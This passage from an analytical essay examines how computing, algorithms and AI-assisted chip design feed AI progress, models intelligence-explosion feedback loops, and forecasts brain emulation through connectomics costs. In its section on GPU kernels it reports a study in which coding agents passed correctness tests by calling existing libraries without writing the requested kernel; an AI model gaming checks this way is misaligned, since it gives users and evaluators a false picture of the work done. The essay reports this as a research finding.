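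*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual formula is wrong for this reason and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise AI's capabilities only while developers have enough training compute to take advantage of them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then bring limited gains until developers had more compute.

The evidence for this dependence on scale is suggestive but relies on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs to which Gundlach and colleagues applied the trend. Their reconstructed total is also 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000, and they did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI adds that AI improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and better data would explain this more easily.

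### Computing power in recent language models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on the computing used to train it, its release date and its developer. Ten times as much computing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

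Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models to computing. The best model at the end of the period was trained with about 5,000 times as much computing as the best one at the start. Improvements in algorithms across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in computing.

Algorithms mattered much more for models trained with less computing power. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. Computing power explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Government restrictions on chips might therefore considerably slow the development of the most advanced models but do much less to stop developers from matching older ones.

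The 80% to 90% credited to computing probably includes some gains that came from algorithms. Mertens and colleagues assume that an improvement in algorithms is worth the same multiple of computing at every scale. Almost all large language models in this period were transformers, so if transformers make better use of extra computing, that advantage would count as an effect of computing.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers could reach with a given amount of computing for initial training. On four of six tests, the limits estimated from older models also held for newer ones, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. Computing thus seems to have constrained some abilities much more than others. However, the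 estimates count only the computing used for initial training, so the gains in mathematics may come partly from extra computing that developers used later.

### Complementarity and the elasticity of substitution

If better algorithms make extra computing more valuable, the two are complementary. The same may be true of computing and the researchers who design algorithms. Let F(K, L) be the research that a company gets done with computing K and labour L. The two inputs are complementary if:

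F(K + 1, L + 1) − F(K, L + 1) > F(K + 1, L) − F(K, L)

The left side is what one more unit of computing adds when the company also has an extra unit of labour, and the right side is what that unit of computing adds without the extra labour.

Complementary inputs can still replace each other to some extent. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates this with curves of hardware and software combinations that play Go equally well. Enough hardware can make up for worse algorithms. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company doing the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more computing per worker.

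Economists often assume that this elasticity is constant, which gives the following production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing, between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and AI systems that can do research multiply the labour by 1,000 while computing for experiments stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so research effort F rises only from 1 to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. The table gives the results for other values.

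| Increase in labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 1,000 times | About 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, the fixed input limits how far research effort can rise, however much labour is added. The limit depends on the weights. If computing had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, research effort could rise almost tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. The inputs are complementary in all three columns under the definition above, but economists often call them complements only when σ is below 1.

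### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computing?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. They measured how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

The estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing. If the two have equal weights, 1,000 times as much labour would multiply research effort by about 330. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would not increase research effort unless the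 company could also run more experiments.

The two versions give different results because AI models grew so quickly. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company with a fixed number of employees buys 100 times as much computing for research. This large increase in response to the lower price suggests a high σ. But if the company's largest model also needs 100 times as much computing as before, the company can run only as many full-size experiments as it used to. Each experiment now costs ten times as much, yet the company still runs the same number per employee, which suggests that labour cannot replace experiments.

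The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is less exposed to this problem, but it fell below the threshold of 1, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed its result, but it changed it completely.

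How much hardware drives AI progress depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, researchers could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments with the same computing power. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs gives reason to doubt that small tests are this informative. An algorithm that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so a company short of computing power might never discover its value.

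Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) had earlier produced an estimate between these extremes in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They examined models published between 2012 and 2021 that classify images or locate objects in them. They measured how much each model improved on the earlier models its authors compared it with, then related this improvement to the amount of computing the model used and to its authors' skill, estimated from their publication records and other data.

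In the combined data from both tasks, 1% more computing was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more skilled labour with 0.28% to 0.30%. Ten times as much computing would therefore make progress about 40% to 50% faster. The results imply that a company should spend between 29% and 44% of its research budget on computing. Equipment usually makes up less than 20% of research spending in American science and engineering, so AI research is unusually dependent on capital.

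Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that σ was very close to 1. Their method uses an approximation that is most accurate near 1, so it is less suited to detecting values far from it. They also measured the computing used for each published model, while Whitfill and Wu were interested in the computing companies use for research. Neither study covers the period in which AI systems began to do a substantial share of AI research.

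Once AI systems do research, computing and labour become harder to separate, because the same chips can run either AI researchers or their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the use of chips to run AI researchers. It treats research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. In the model, better AI lets each chip do more of the tasks AI can handle and reduces the share that only humans can do. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing for experiments, so it cannot resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

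### Companies' own knowledge of computing

A company can also benefit from knowing how to build and use fast computers. In *The determinants of AI innovation across European firms*, Igna and Venturini studied 20,192 European companies that applied for digital technology patents between 1995 and 2016. Only 625 of them applied for AI patents. The companies with the most patents in information and communication technology were the most likely to patent in AI.

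Among companies that did patent in AI, Igna and Venturini related each year's AI patents to the company's earlier inventions, the scale of its research and its neighbours' inventions. Companies produced more AI patents if they already had expertise in high-speed computing, data analysis or communication networks. In later years, expertise in cognition and imaging also helped. These two areas are close to AI, so overlapping patent categories may explain part of that link.

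Igna and Venturini used only earlier inventions to predict AI patents, and adjusted for each company's past tendency to patent. This makes it less likely that AI work led to the computing expertise, but a company planning to enter AI could have built up that expertise first. They also didn't know how much training data each company used.

They found that companies also benefited from other businesses' inventions in information and communication technology, but only if they were at the frontier of AI. Better computing technology may therefore do more for companies that already know how to use it. Patents cannot show how much a company gained from chips it bought or rented, so a developer that rented thousands of processors but held no computing patents would appear to have had no help from hardware.

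## Measuring what AI does in return for chips and computing

AI affects chips in return through three channels, and each needs its own measurement. Engineers use AI to design chips and to write the software that runs on them. AI companies spend so much on computing that they pay for new generations of chips. Their data centres use up parts that the makers of other products need.

| Channel | What to measure | What to compare it with |
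|---|---|---|
| AI as a design tool | Quality of the chip, or the time needed to design it | The best design possible without AI |
| AI as a source of demand | Spending on chip development, and how fast chips improve | Chip development if AI companies bought less |
| AI as a rival for parts | Price and output of other products that use the parts | Price and output without the AI orders |

### AlphaChip and its critics

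A chip contains large blocks, such as banks of memory, and a great many tiny logic cells. The positions of the large blocks affect the chip's speed, size and power use. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google researchers introduced the system now called AlphaChip, which learns to place these blocks by trial and error. It puts them on a grid one at a time, and a conventional program then positions the small cells. The system receives a score based on the length and congestion of the wiring and how tightly the parts are packed.

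A 2021 article in Nature reported that AlphaChip, an AI method for designing chip layouts, matched or beat human designers in under six hours. Google's engineers had compared its layouts with ones that a professional design team had spent several weeks refining with commercial software. A group of chip-design researchers later tested the method and found that human experts and older software did better.

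Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had not run the method properly. They said the critics had skipped a step in which AlphaChip is supposed to practise on other chips first. For one processor, an unpractised version needed 48 hours to approach what a practised one produced in six. According to the reply, the critics had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience, stopped some training runs too early and tested it on older chip technology. In a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Licence agreements prevent Google from publishing the details.

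The critics addressed most of these objections in a later version of their study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google had released, ran about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before, trained for twice as long as recommended and added more modern designs. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones. Annealing got the best score in six of nine test cases, and AlphaChip in the other three. The pre-trained AlphaChip did better than annealing on signal timing in six cases, but human experts beat it in five of the six cases involving large designs. A commercial program produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases.

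AlphaChip also needed far more computing than either alternative. For one large design, it used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing used about 900 and the commercial program used fewer than three.

The study also shows that a convenient score can be a misleading measure of progress. On the large designs, AlphaChip's layouts scored better for congestion than the human ones, but this brought no practical benefit, because both could be wired with few or no errors in the finished designs.

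Google's best evidence is that its chip designers kept using the system. They adopted 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Goldie and colleagues point out that Google would be unlikely to put inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar product to support a research paper. AlphaChip may also work better inside Google, where it can be trained on earlier TPUs that outsiders cannot see. But adoption does not measure how much better the chips became, and in public tests the gain over the best conventional tools is roughly zero or negative. Goldie and colleagues developed AlphaChip, and Kahng helped develop one of the programs it competed with, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

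### Better use of existing chips

AI can also make more computing available without changing any chip. In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automated tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made an operation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

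The two training figures differ so much because the operation took up only about 5% of training time.

A saving of 0.7% is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but it is small compared with normal progress in hardware. If computing per dollar grows by 40% a year, as it did for the graphics processors typically used in machine learning, it grows by 0.7% in about a week.

Much of this work involves kernels, short programs that tell a chip how to carry out one operation. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels for several types of chip. The system sped up production workloads by 1.25 to 17 times and cut development time from weeks to hours. The highest speedup is probably due as much to the slowness of the old code as to the AI.

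A fairer measure is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that a kernel reaches. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six leading coding agents on operations from a production computing cluster, giving more weight to the operations that used the most time. The best agent reached only about 10% of the maximum. Agents often passed the correctness tests by calling an existing software library instead of writing a kernel. In a case study, an agent given measurements of its code's performance and a collection of expert knowledge matched or beat hand-tuned code.

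Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* that agents wrote faster kernels when experts suggested what to try. Both studies date from July 2026, when much of the benefit still depended on a small number of human specialists. Newer models may need less help.

Software can bring a chip closer to its maximum speed but cannot raise the maximum, so a kernel that already reaches half that speed can become at most twice as fast. But software improvements can spread to millions of installed chips in days, while a better chip takes years to develop and helps only those who buy it.

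A researcher has to decide which of these gains count as hardware progress. Our World in Data's measure, which divides a chip's theoretical speed by its price, would leave out AlphaEvolve's savings. A measure of useful work per dollar would include them, but the researcher could then count them twice, because they might also appear in estimates of algorithmic progress. The choice of measure makes a large difference. 张 reports in *谷歌AI基建主管谈* that Amin Vahdat, Google's head of AI infrastructure, thinks software probably adds at least as much capacity as new hardware.

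### Better chips

The clearest evidence that AI improves chips themselves comes from circuit design. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already optimised heavily. By May 2026, Google was using the system regularly to design TPUs and had built one of its circuits into the next generation, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Google did not publish how much the circuit improved the chip.

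*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models redesigned parts of Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running AI models. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), the changes shrank the logic cells in the chip's vector unit by about 13% and those in its matrix unit by about 10%, and engineers confirmed the improvements in the manufactured chip. OpenAI's models also improved important blocks of a leading AMD graphics processor by up to 14% on measures of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this was about a year's normal progress in less than five months, a pace at least 2.4 times the usual one.

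These percentages apply to parts of a chip. If the redesigned units took up 30% of Jalapeño (an invented figure), making them 13% smaller would shrink the chip by about 4%. Even if the whole chip became 13% smaller and its cost fell in proportion, computing per dollar would rise by only 15%, which is about five months of progress at 40% a year. The effect on the pace of progress depends on whether AI can find similar savings in every generation, since a circuit's unnecessary bits can be removed only once.

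AI can also shorten the design process. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI developed Jalapeño in half the usual time. Suppose a chip normally takes two years to design and another year to manufacture and test. Halving the design time would cut the total from three years to two, so a company could release new chips 50% more often. But each new chip might bring a smaller improvement, because part of the gain between generations comes from better manufacturing, which faster design does not speed up.

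AI agents can now design simple chips on their own. In *Design Conductor* (2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin gave a 219-word description of a processor to an agent, which produced a complete layout in 12 hours. The processor performs about as well as a budget Intel chip from 2011. Some people in the industry pointed out that the agent's language models may have seen similar public designs in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an improved agent worked for about 80 hours to design a chip that accelerates a recent method of compressing AI models' working memory. These results are strong evidence that AI can save engineers time, but not that it can already improve on the best chips.

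### How AI spending pays for new chips

Developing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million of them, so a specialised chip needs a large market. If a specialised chip cost $80 million to develop and each copy saved its owner $1,000 compared with a general-purpose chip, the owner would need 80,000 copies to recover the development cost. As demand for AI grows, companies can afford to develop chips for narrower tasks.

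Google's recent TPUs are an example. The company expected to spend more than $200 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly on data centres. It had previously used a single TPU design to both train and run AI models. Running models was on course to take up half or more of all its AI computing, so in 2026 Google made a separate chip for each job. Each chip can still do the other's work, though less efficiently, because Google could not predict the balance of demand over the six years it expects to use the chips. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems, bringing the year's total to four.

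Counting new chips is a weak way to measure this effect, as is counting papers, because four variants of a chip may contain less new engineering than one thorough redesign. A better approach would be to measure how much more companies spend on chip development when AI demand rises, and then how much faster chips improve as a result.

The unexpected jump in demand after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a possible natural experiment for testing whether demand from AI improves chips. Researchers could compare AI processors with chips that AI companies rarely buy, such as those in cars, before and after the release. The comparison would overstate the benefit if chip companies moved engineers from car chips to AI chips, a problem that also arises in measuring AlphaFold's effect on protein research.

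### How AI competes for memory chips

When factories cannot make more parts, AI companies' orders leave less for everyone else, as in the memory shortage of 2026. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from the market research company IDC that long-term contracts and AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip.

IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14%. It expects prices to rise a further 16.5% in 2027 and shipments to fall another 12.6% (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*). Personal computers face similar falls in shipments. The shortage has already reduced smartphone shipments, which were 22% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (IDC, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record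 High of 22% in Q3 2026*). But the forecasts are changing quickly. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, predicted a steeper fall of 16.7% for the year.

This is a coupling with a negative sign, because growth in AI reduces the output of another industry. To estimate its size, a researcher would need to know how many phones companies would have shipped without the shortage. If shipments would otherwise have grown by 1%, the shortage reduced them by about 15%. If AI companies' use of memory doubled over the same period, the elasticity of phone shipments with respect to that use would be about −0.15. (The 1% and the doubling are invented.)

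The rise in the average price is harder to interpret, because companies may stop making cheap phones. Suppose half of all phones cost $200 and half cost $800, for an average of $500. If companies stop making half of the cheap phones, the average rises to $600, although no phone has become more expensive. Comparing the same models over time would avoid this problem.

Phone shipments also don't measure how fast phone technology is improving. Fewer sales may leave companies with less money for research, but that effect would take longer to appear and would need its own measurement. The coupling could also change from negative to positive, because high prices give memory companies a reason to build factories, which could eventually make memory cheaper for phone makers too. IDC expects no recovery in phone shipments before 2028, so a study that ended in 2027 would capture the harm and miss any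 later benefit.

### How the feedback loop works

AI and hardware form a loop, because each affects the other. Suppose that 10% faster hardware progress makes AI progress 5% faster, an elasticity of 0.5, and that 10% faster AI progress makes hardware progress 2% faster, an elasticity of 0.2. The second figure is the net effect of all three channels. It might consist of 0.15 from design and 0.15 from demand, minus 0.1 from competition for parts. (These figures are also invented.)

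Multiplying the two elasticities gives the loop gain, the share of a push that returns after one trip around the loop. Here it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If a government programme speeds up hardware progress by 10%, the first trip adds 1%, the second 0.1%, and so on. The total is:

final effect = initial push ÷ (1 − loop gain)

Hardware progress therefore ends up about 11.1% faster instead of 10%, so the feedback loop multiplies the initial speedup by 1.11. AI progress ends up about 5.6% faster.

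| Loop gain | Initial push multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

As the gain approaches 1, small errors in the elasticities matter more, as they did in Pichler and colleagues' network model. A researcher who estimated the gain at 0.9, give or take 0.05, could only place the multiplier between about 7 and 20. At a gain of 1 or more, each trip adds at least as much as the one before, and the formula no longer applies. Progress would keep accelerating until a shortage or physical limit lowered one of the elasticities.

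The formula gives the final result but not how long it takes. AI can rewrite a kernel in hours, but a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, and a chip factory takes years to build. With a gain of 0.5, a 10% push eventually becomes 20%. The effect reaches 17.5% after two trips around the loop, which takes six months if each trip takes three months, and six years if each takes three years. A slow loop could therefore have a gain above 1 and still look weak for years.

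### How strong could the feedback become?

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that progress accelerates rapidly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip technology, or chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate software work first and chip production last. The software loop is the fastest because developers only need to train a new model, while the production loop requires building new factories.

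Even if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, Forethought argues, the loops could do so together. The gains add up, because every loop starts and ends with progress in AI. These invented gains show how that could happen:

| Loops in operation | Combined gain | Initial push multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Software and chip technology | 0.9 | 10 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 1.1 | No fixed limit |

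Measuring the software loop alone could therefore badly underestimate AI's long-run effect on its own progress. But this argument depends on the size of the other gains, and no study has measured them well enough to determine whether the total is above or below 1.

Physical limits will probably hold the hardware loops back. Vahdat considers electricity the most basic constraint on expanding AI computing, ahead of chips and manufacturing capacity, and Google plans its supply with power companies years in advance. Better chip designs reduce the power needed for each calculation but do not increase the electricity supply. AI companies also face a memory shortage. They have plenty of money to spend, but IDC does not expect supply to catch up for about two years. If more design work cannot easily replace factories and electricity (a low elasticity of substitution), making design much faster will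 soon stop helping.

These limits slow the chip-production loop most. They affect software less, since a more efficient program needs no new factory and can reduce the demand for power. AI could also help ease some of the limits. Substrate, which is developing chip-manufacturing technology, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of printing circuits onto silicon several times faster. This could help its engineers improve manufacturing, but faster simulations make computing cheaper only after someone has built the machines and the factory.

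## Predicting which capabilities arrive first

AI speeds up some kinds of work much more than others. It can rewrite a program in hours, but a human brain would still need several weeks of chemical treatment before anyone could scan it. Faster progress in AI can therefore change the order in which other technologies arrive. A forecaster can predict that order in four steps:

1. List everything each technology needs before it can exist.
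2. Estimate how long each of these prerequisites will take, and how much AI or cheaper computing will speed it up.
3. Find the slowest prerequisite, because the technology cannot arrive before it.
4. Simulate the arrival of the competing technologies many times and count how often each comes first.

The table applies the first three steps to whole brain emulation, with invented figures. It assumes that different teams can work on all the prerequisites at once.

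| Prerequisite | Years needed at today's pace | Speed-up from AI | Years needed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers that can run the model | 12 | 1.2 times | 10 |
| Scanning the brain | 24 | 1.2 times | 20 |
| Correcting the map of its wiring | 40 | 10 times | 4 |
| Rules for how neurons behave and change | 30 | 1.25 times | 24 |

Without AI, emulation would arrive in 40 years, when the correction methods were ready. With AI, it would arrive in 24 years, when researchers had worked out the rules for neurons. Making correction another ten times faster would not make emulation arrive any sooner. If one step has to wait for another to finish, the forecaster adds their times together instead of using the longer one.

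The fourth step accounts for uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random date for each prerequisite from the range that the forecaster considers plausible, and the technology arrives on the latest of these dates. The computer does the same for the rival technology, records which came first and repeats the process thousands of times. If both technologies need cheaper computing, each run has to use the same computing date for both. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) applied this method to emulation.

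### Hidden bottlenecks

Forecasters can easily get the list of prerequisites wrong. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts of brain emulation consider only some of the technologies it needs. A slow technology missing from a forecast could delay emulation even if every technology in the forecast arrived on time.

The delay can be large even when no single technology looks slow. Suppose that emulation needs ten technologies, each expected to take 20 years with a standard deviation of five years, and that their arrival times are independent. A forecaster who considered only one of them would predict emulation in 20 years, but the last of the ten would arrive after about 27.7 years on average.

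Alstott also argues that forecasters can identify bottlenecks from imprecise forecasts. Suppose emulation needs an eleventh technology that will probably take 30 years, with the same standard deviation as the other ten. That technology would arrive last about 66% of the time, compared with 9% if it were like the others. Researchers who want emulation sooner would then know to focus on it.

People tend to forecast a later date for a technology when they can list more of its prerequisites. Someone who knows the obstacles to brain emulation in detail, but has only a vague idea of the obstacles to advanced AI, may wrongly conclude that AI will come first. Forecasters should examine both technologies in equal detail before comparing them.

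### Three routes to advanced AI

Eth listed the main prerequisites of three routes to human-level AI.

| Route | Main prerequisites |
|---|---|
| AI built from the ground up | Computing hardware and AI research |
| Neuromorphic AI | Computing hardware and an understanding of the brain's general principles |
| Whole brain emulation | Computing hardware, detailed knowledge of neurons and nanoscale neural probes |

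Nanoscale neural probes are tiny sensors that would record many electrical and chemical signals throughout a living brain. In 2017, when none existed, Eth expected them to be the bottleneck for emulation, because much of the brain's processing happens inside neurons and synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Electron microscopes can show these structures only in dead tissue. MRI scanners work on living brains, but their images are too coarse, and electrodes that measure single cells can follow only a few at a time.

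Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had proposed a route without such probes. As Eth described it, many automated microscopes would scan a preserved brain, and researchers would learn the rules of neuron behavior from laboratory experiments. Eth doubted that this approach would capture enough detail, partly because neurons can behave differently in a dish than in a living brain.

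### How far brain mapping has come

AI's effect on emulation is easiest to measure in connectomics, where AI software traces neurons through microscope images. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces (a split error) or joins two neurons (a merge error). People then correct these mistakes, a step called proofreading.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Progress in mapping |
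|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the female brain; 166,000 in the male brain and nerve cord | Complete, corrected maps of both |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre traced (0.2% of the brain), with about 1,700 neurons fully corrected |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre traced, with 104 neurons fully corrected |

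The mouse and human figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that other teams were already working on mouse samples ten times larger.

The FlyWire project reports that its map of the female fly's brain contains 139,255 corrected neurons. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* says that correcting them took 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Sebastian Seung, who helped lead the project, said that nobody could have mapped the whole brain by hand. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents the male map, which Google produced with the Janelia research campus and other partners.

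A mouse brain is about a thousand times larger, and its neurons are harder to trace. Pyramidal neurons, a common type, have long, fine branches, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting the nearby branches of just one takes about 40 hours. *Scaling up connectomics*, from the British medical research charity Wellcome, estimated that correcting a whole mouse brain with the technology of the time might take about 100,000 person-years.

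### How much AI has reduced correction work

Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a model on people's earlier corrections to the male fly map. Part of the correction work is checking pairs of fragments that the tracing software flags as possible joins, and only about 20% of these suggestions are right. If people checked only the 20% of suggestions that the model picked out, they would still find 90% of the correct joins. The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes this as a 20% saving in time, but the saving is 80%.

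That figure applies to only one part of the correction work. Huang and colleagues also used the model to attach 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, which would have taken people about four years. This raised the share of the fly's synapses that connect identified neurons by only 1.3 percentage points.

The savings reported for other tools vary widely. *Probe-EM* (2026) cut manual correction time by 33.4%. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Google's PATHFINDER lets people correct 84 times as much tissue in the same time, but other researchers still need to confirm this on different brains and kinds of image.

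Another Google result suggests a smaller improvement. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that adding artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by 4.4%, and estimates that this would save 157 person-years of correction on a whole mouse brain. If correction time is proportional to the number of errors, PATHFINDER would have needed about 3,600 person-years of correction without the added shapes. That is a 28-fold reduction from Wellcome's estimate, only a third of the 84-fold figure.

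### When correction stops being the main cost

Making one step cheaper has a limited effect on the cost of the whole project. Suppose that correction makes up 80% of the cost of a brain map and AI makes it ten times cheaper. Correction then costs 8% of the original total, while the other steps still cost 20%. The new total is 28% of the original, so the map is only about 3.6 times cheaper. If imaging accounts for most of the other costs, it becomes the largest expense and limits further savings.

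*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's cost estimates for a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $300 million. Aligning the images and tracing the neurons would cost $400 million a year for two years, and correction would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The table uses $7 billion for correction.

| Cost of correction | Total cost | Reduction in total cost | Correction's share of the total |
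|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $8.1 billion | – | 86% |
| 10 times lower | $1.8 billion | 4.5 times | 39% |
| 28 times lower | $1.35 billion | 6 times | 19% |
| 84 times lower | $1.18 billion | 6.8 times | 7% |
| Zero | $1.1 billion | 7.4 times | 0% |

The last column also gives an elasticity. Making correction 1% cheaper reduces the total cost by 0.86% at first, but by only 0.07% after an 84-fold improvement. Extrapolating from early measurements of AI's effect on brain mapping would badly overestimate later gains.

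The starting cost is uncertain too. Zanichelli and colleagues say correcting a mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion. One of them repeats the estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion in a separate essay (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*). If correction cost $1 billion and the other steps cost the same as in the table, an 84-fold improvement would cut the total by less than half.

### What would hold up emulation next

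Imaging is mostly physical work. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human brain, which is about 2,400 times larger, would take roughly 190,000 machine-years. A newer method swells the tissue so that its fine details are visible under cheaper light microscopes. With faster optics, this method could reduce the figure to about 16,000 machine-years, but nobody has yet combined those optics with the necessary tissue preparation.

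Some of the money now going into connectomics is for imaging. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to give more biologists access to this imaging. The project's leader, Davi Bock, runs the laboratory that took 21 million images for the fruit fly map.

Even a perfect wiring map would not be enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had a complete map of the worm's nervous system for nearly four decades but still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. They also need the rules for how its neurons respond and change. To measure learning directly, they would have to watch the same synapses in a living brain for hours or days, but the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue.

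Recording activity is difficult for similar reasons. Microscopes can pick out individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and the largest recordings cover about a million of its 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend studying small animals to learn how to predict activity from wiring. Emulation may not need Eth's probes if this succeeds, but if it fails, the real bottleneck will be the lack of measurements inside living brains, as Eth argued.

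Computing is further ahead than brain mapping. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that included all 86 billion neurons of a human brain and ran at 1/120 of normal speed on 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, because no detailed map of it exists.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book, points out that the order in which the prerequisites for brain emulation arrive affects how much warning people would get. If computing came last, researchers could run slow or partial emulations for years before a fast one was affordable. If scanning or modelling came last, enough computers might already exist to run many emulations at once. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 human emulations at normal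 speed.

The same memo concludes that emulation is unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. AGI could remove the need for human correction, but preparing tissue, testing the method on mice and scanning a person's brain would probably still take a year or more. The memo also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest AI affects the timing of emulation much more than emulation research affects the timing of AI.

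### Why order can be easier to predict than dates

Suppose that technology A will probably arrive in 20 years and technology B in 25, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The chance that A comes first depends on how uncertain the gap between them is:

standard deviation of the gap = √(a² + b² − 2rab)

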